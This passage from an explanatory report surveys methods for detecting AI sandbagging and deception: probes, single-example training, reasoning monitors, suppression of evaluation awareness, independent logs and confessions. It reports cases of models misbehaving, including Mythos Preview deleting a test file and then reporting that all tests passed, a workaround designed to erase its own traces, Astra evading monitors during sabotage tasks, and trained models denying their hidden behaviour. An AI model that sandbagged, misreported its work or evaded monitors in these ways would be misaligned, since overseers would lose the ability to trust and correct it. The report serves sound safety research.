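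Results from a wider range of models are less encouraging. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models told to lie, and found that detection worked better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as inventing academic citations or doing badly at mathematics in English. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe like the blue team's fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on lies from the trained models. A new probe, which read the activations as the model answered "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

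Detectors with the same balanced accuracy of 0.65 can perform differently. One might catch 31% of lies and wrongly flag 1% of honest answers, while another catches 50% and wrongly flags 20%. If 5% of answers are lies, a flag from the first detector has a 62% chance of being right, and a flag from the second has only a 12% chance. An evaluator therefore needs to know both error rates, measured on material like her own. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how an influential earlier study had set its threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive answers caught from at least 96% to 73%, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%.

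One difficulty is knowing whether a model is lying at all. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat it automatically. Cooney and colleagues doubt that many of the models in earlier experiments held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so some of the published failures and successes may mean little. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites further evidence that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly between kinds of deception. For now, a high probe score is a reason to investigate a model, but a low score is only weak evidence that it isn't deceptive.

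### Restoring a hidden ability by training

In the second phase, the blue team repeatedly trained a suspect model on a single correct answer that a stronger model had written to a test question. One example can teach a model very little about science or programming, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. The team trained four of the five models this way but did not have time to do this with Yew, the one it suspected most.

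Cedar improved sharply on the tests it had been failing, by roughly as much as it had hidden, and the team's credence rose from 25% to 96%. Training Oak on the security test would have raised its score by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time to try this. The team had trained Oak only on other tests, which did not raise its security score, and wrongly became less suspicious. The results differed because Cedar sandbagged more widely. Training Cedar on one science answer also raised its security score by 17 points, while Oak was hiding a single ability that training on other subjects did not affect.

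Honest models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves from the example. A gain can also overstate how much a model was sandbagging. The password raised Oak's security score by only 13 points, so more than half of its 35-point gain must have come from something other than the sandbagging that the password switched off.

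Suppose that 5% of models are sandbaggers, and that training raises the scores of 90% of sandbaggers and 20% of honest models by at least 10 points. A model that gains this much then has a 19% chance of being a sandbagger. The false alarms hardly matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, since training has brought out the ability either way. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the study, argues that detection is still worth pursuing because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

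The same summary points out that outside testers often cannot train the models they examine, and that for open-ended work nobody may be able to write a perfect example. Developers could instead use reinforcement learning, but this works only if the model sometimes makes a good attempt. If a model shows its full ability once in 10,000 attempts and training samples 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of those samples will show it. A strategic model might also do well whenever it recognised training and sandbag elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues did not test models that resist in this way, and they warn that their models may have been easier to restore than real sandbaggers.

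### Written reasoning

The sandbaggers in the game had learned to underperform directly, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model without such training would have to decide when to fail, by how much and how to make the failure believable. Taylor and colleagues think catching a model's reasoning about these choices may be the best hope of detecting sandbagging.

In the experiment by Cooney and colleagues, a second model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the 13 trained models, well above any probe. This score overstates how well the method would work elsewhere, because the researchers had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They did this to check that the models really held their hidden beliefs, but it favours a detector that reads reasoning.

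Readable reasoning can still carry a hidden code, for example in the choice between a numbered list and bullet points. Anthropic tested for this by training one copy of a basic version of Mythos Preview on 9,000 pieces of the model's mathematical reasoning and another copy on paraphrases of them. Paraphrasing would have destroyed most codes of this kind, but the two copies did about equally well at mathematics, so any code contributed little to the model's performance there. The test cannot detect what the model leaves out, and a model penalized for visible bad intentions can learn to leave out the information a monitor needs.

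The newest evidence suggests this signal is weakening. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of a model's control over its own reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

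OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of a hidden code. But those instructions do not explain the whole decline in monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, quotes OpenAI as saying that its standard evaluations also showed a decrease. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which calls the fall "substantial".

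The decline also makes some of Astra's good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better behaviour, and it may be right. But if the monitor depended on written reasoning and its catch rate had dropped from 80% to 40%, the number of flags would have halved without any change in conduct. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need to know how often the monitor catches known misconduct by each model.

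It is unclear how much of the change comes from Astra's design. Forkast attributes it to an architecture that repeats some of its computation internally, which makes its traces less legible. Several experts told Fortune (2026) they were mainly worried that other companies might copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

Monitors can also mistake innocent reasoning for a sign of deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes between a model that reasons about how someone will grade it and one that acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. An evaluator who flags every mention of a grader will mostly catch models that are trying to understand the task.

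### Changing the conditions

A model that behaves well only under test should behave differently when the test doesn't look like one. The evaluator can change how recognizable the test is and compare the results, much as Bollen and Pool compared hedge fund returns before audits with returns at other times.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a small model that, when told to do badly on multiple-choice questions, chose the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time. Shuffling the options is a simple change that can help detect this, because a genuine mistake should usually follow the tempting wrong answer to its new place, while a crude deliberate one stays in the same position. But according to the paper, a more sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of answers of a weaker one.

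Evaluators can also add random noise to a model's weights, hoping to disrupt the sandbagging before the ability it hides. Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game. On average, the best score across several noise levels was 9.4% above the starting score on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 3.8% above it on tasks where it was not. Choosing the best of several scores produces some apparent gain even without sandbagging, and the difference between the two gains was too inconsistent to identify a sandbagger reliably.

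The greatest obstacle is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. Anthropic measured this in Mythos Preview with a tool that turns activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. After removing test conversations that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, it found that 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of a test and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the aware turns, the model did not mention the test in its reasoning or its answer. In one scenario, a supposed customer of an illegal online market asked for help buying highly enriched uranium. The model refused and wrote about the real dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the description of its activations referred to a "safety evaluation context".

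Only seven of about 2,700 turns from ordinary programming sessions (0.3%) showed signs that the model suspected a test. The model therefore seems able to tell some tests from real work, which a concealer would need to do to behave well only when watched. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this ability, because programming sessions are mostly routine and the tests were dramatic. Anthropic warns that a model might also suspect a test more often in high-stakes real situations. The measurement is also uncertain, because a separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

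Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently because of it. To find out, Anthropic tried to suppress the recognition. It recorded the activations for pairs of prompts that differed in whether an agent recognised a test, and took the difference as a direction $v$. During new tests it changed the activations to

$$h' = h - 0.1\,v,$$

where $v$ has about the same overall size as the model's normal activations. The factor of 0.1 was roughly the strongest intervention that left the model's writing intact. Anthropic did the same with directions for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when observed. As a control, it used directions from unrelated sentences, such as a train arriving or leaving.

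With the awareness suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. It became more willing to help people who wanted to misuse it, but it deceived users only slightly more, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Its overall rate of misconduct was still lower than that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 without suppression. The ordinary tests had therefore made the model look somewhat, but not dramatically, better than it was.

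That conclusion assumes the intervention removed awareness of tests and little else. The direction may also represent a more general suspicion that a situation is not what it seems. A model needs that suspicion to refuse a malicious user, which could explain why the largest effect was on misuse. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model, and a weak intervention may leave much of the awareness in place. OpenAI added a similar caution to its Astra system card in September, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

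### Records the model does not control

An evaluator can compare a model's reports with records kept by other systems, as the SEC could have compared Madoff's statements with the Depository Trust Company's records. For an AI system, these records could be a log of commands, a history of file changes, or a count of the computing time it used.

In one of the Mythos Preview cases, Anthropic asked the model to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that deleting a file was different from modifying it. It then reported that all five tests passed. This was true, and an evaluator who read only the report would have thought the repair was successful. A list of changed files would have shown the deletion.

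The log must be kept where the model cannot alter it. When an early version of Mythos Preview worked around its file permissions, it designed the workaround to disable itself after running, and explained in a comment that this would keep later comparisons of the files clean. Comparing the files before and after might therefore have shown nothing, but a separate log of each command as it ran would still have contained the workaround.

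Such logs are too large for people to read. Suppose that a million sessions contain 10 cover-ups, which is about the upper limit Anthropic gave for early versions of Mythos Preview. A rule that caught all 10 but also flagged 0.1% of the honest sessions would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Models can have good reasons to delete files, so a better rule looks for discrepancies between the log and the model's report, such as a deletion that the report leaves out. Honest summaries also leave things out, so reviewers need to look for an explanation before they accuse the model of deception.

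The evaluator can also have someone else run the model's program on new data or repeat its experiment. Another method draws on Fisher's observation that some of Mendel's numbers matched a mistaken prediction. The evaluator puts a wrong answer where the model is not supposed to look, and a submission that matches it probably came from there. Widening the confidence interval would not hide the copying, because the central figure would still be recognisably wrong. The trap might fail against a model that suspects it. It could also catch a model that came across the answer by accident, as Mythos Preview did, though an honest model would report having seen it.

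These checks work best against false claims about what a model did. They are much weaker against sandbagging, because no log records an ability that the model did not use. The nearest equivalent is to compare the model's test results with its ordinary use. If a model fails security tests but solves similar problems for customers, its work for customers is evidence of what it can do.

### Asking the model

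The easiest method is to question the model. In the audit game, the blue team questioned the models and tried to trick them into incriminating themselves, but the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the honest models. The 13 models that Cooney and colleagues trained acknowledged their hidden behaviour in their reasoning but denied it in their answers, as they had been taught to. A denial from a model that may be deceptive is therefore very weak evidence that it is honest.

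Developers could train models to report their own misconduct. Cooney and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to make a model confess when someone asks whether it lied, though they did not test this. The developer would create situations in which she already knows what the model did, and reward it for a true account. If this works, the model would also tell the truth when nobody else knows what it did.

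The reward has to be large enough to make confession worthwhile, but not so large that cheating and confessing pays better than honest work. Suppose that honest work earns $h$ on average, a successful cheat earns $u$, a cheat that somebody catches costs $D$, and a confession earns $c$. If the chance of being caught is $q$, a model that cares only about reward will work honestly, and will confess if it has cheated, when

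$$(1-q)\,u - qD < c < h.$$

With $u = 1$, $D = 1$ and $h = 0.7$, no value of $c$ satisfies this unless $q$ is above 15%. Under these assumptions, confession works only if the other methods already catch a fair share of the cheating, so it cannot replace them. A model could also learn to confess only in situations that resemble the ones its developer can check.

Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware of them enough to report them, so even an honest model might not confess. They also found that Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind both sandbaggers in the audit game, described itself unreliably. Models also confess falsely, and Cooney and colleagues had to filter out cases in which a model answered honestly and then said it had lied. A confession is most useful when it contains something the evaluator can check, such as the name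 of a file the model deleted.

### The remaining signals

The methods differ most in how easily a model can shape what the evaluator sees.

| Signal | What it observes | Can the model shape it? | Evidence so far | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and transcripts | Answers and visible actions | Yes, for example by imitating a weaker model | The audit team missed one of two sandbaggers and suspected all three honest models | Odd habits and wrong expectations of ability |
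| Internal activations | Patterns linked to deception | Possibly, especially after training against the probe | Probes exposed one of two sandbaggers, but scored only 0.52 to 0.65 on models trained to lie | Unusual phrasing and a poor baseline |
| Further training | Ability that appears after a correct example | Possibly, by doing well only during training | One example restored the hidden ability of both sandbaggers | Honest models that also improve |
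| Written reasoning | Stated plans and motives | Yes, and Astra has more control over it than its predecessor | A reader scored 0.82 on unusually readable reasoning, but Astra sandbagged undetected when pushed to evade monitoring | Innocent reasoning about graders |
| Changed conditions | Differences between tests and other settings | Yes, if it still recognises the test | Suppressing awareness of tests moderately increased misconduct in Mythos Preview | Changes that affect honest behaviour too |
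| Logs and independent checks | Actions and results recorded elsewhere | Only if it can alter the log or predict the check | Individual cases, with no measured detection rate | Legitimate deletions and accidental access |
| Self-reports | The model's own account | Yes | Direct questions failed in the audit game, and 13 trained models denied what they did | False confessions |
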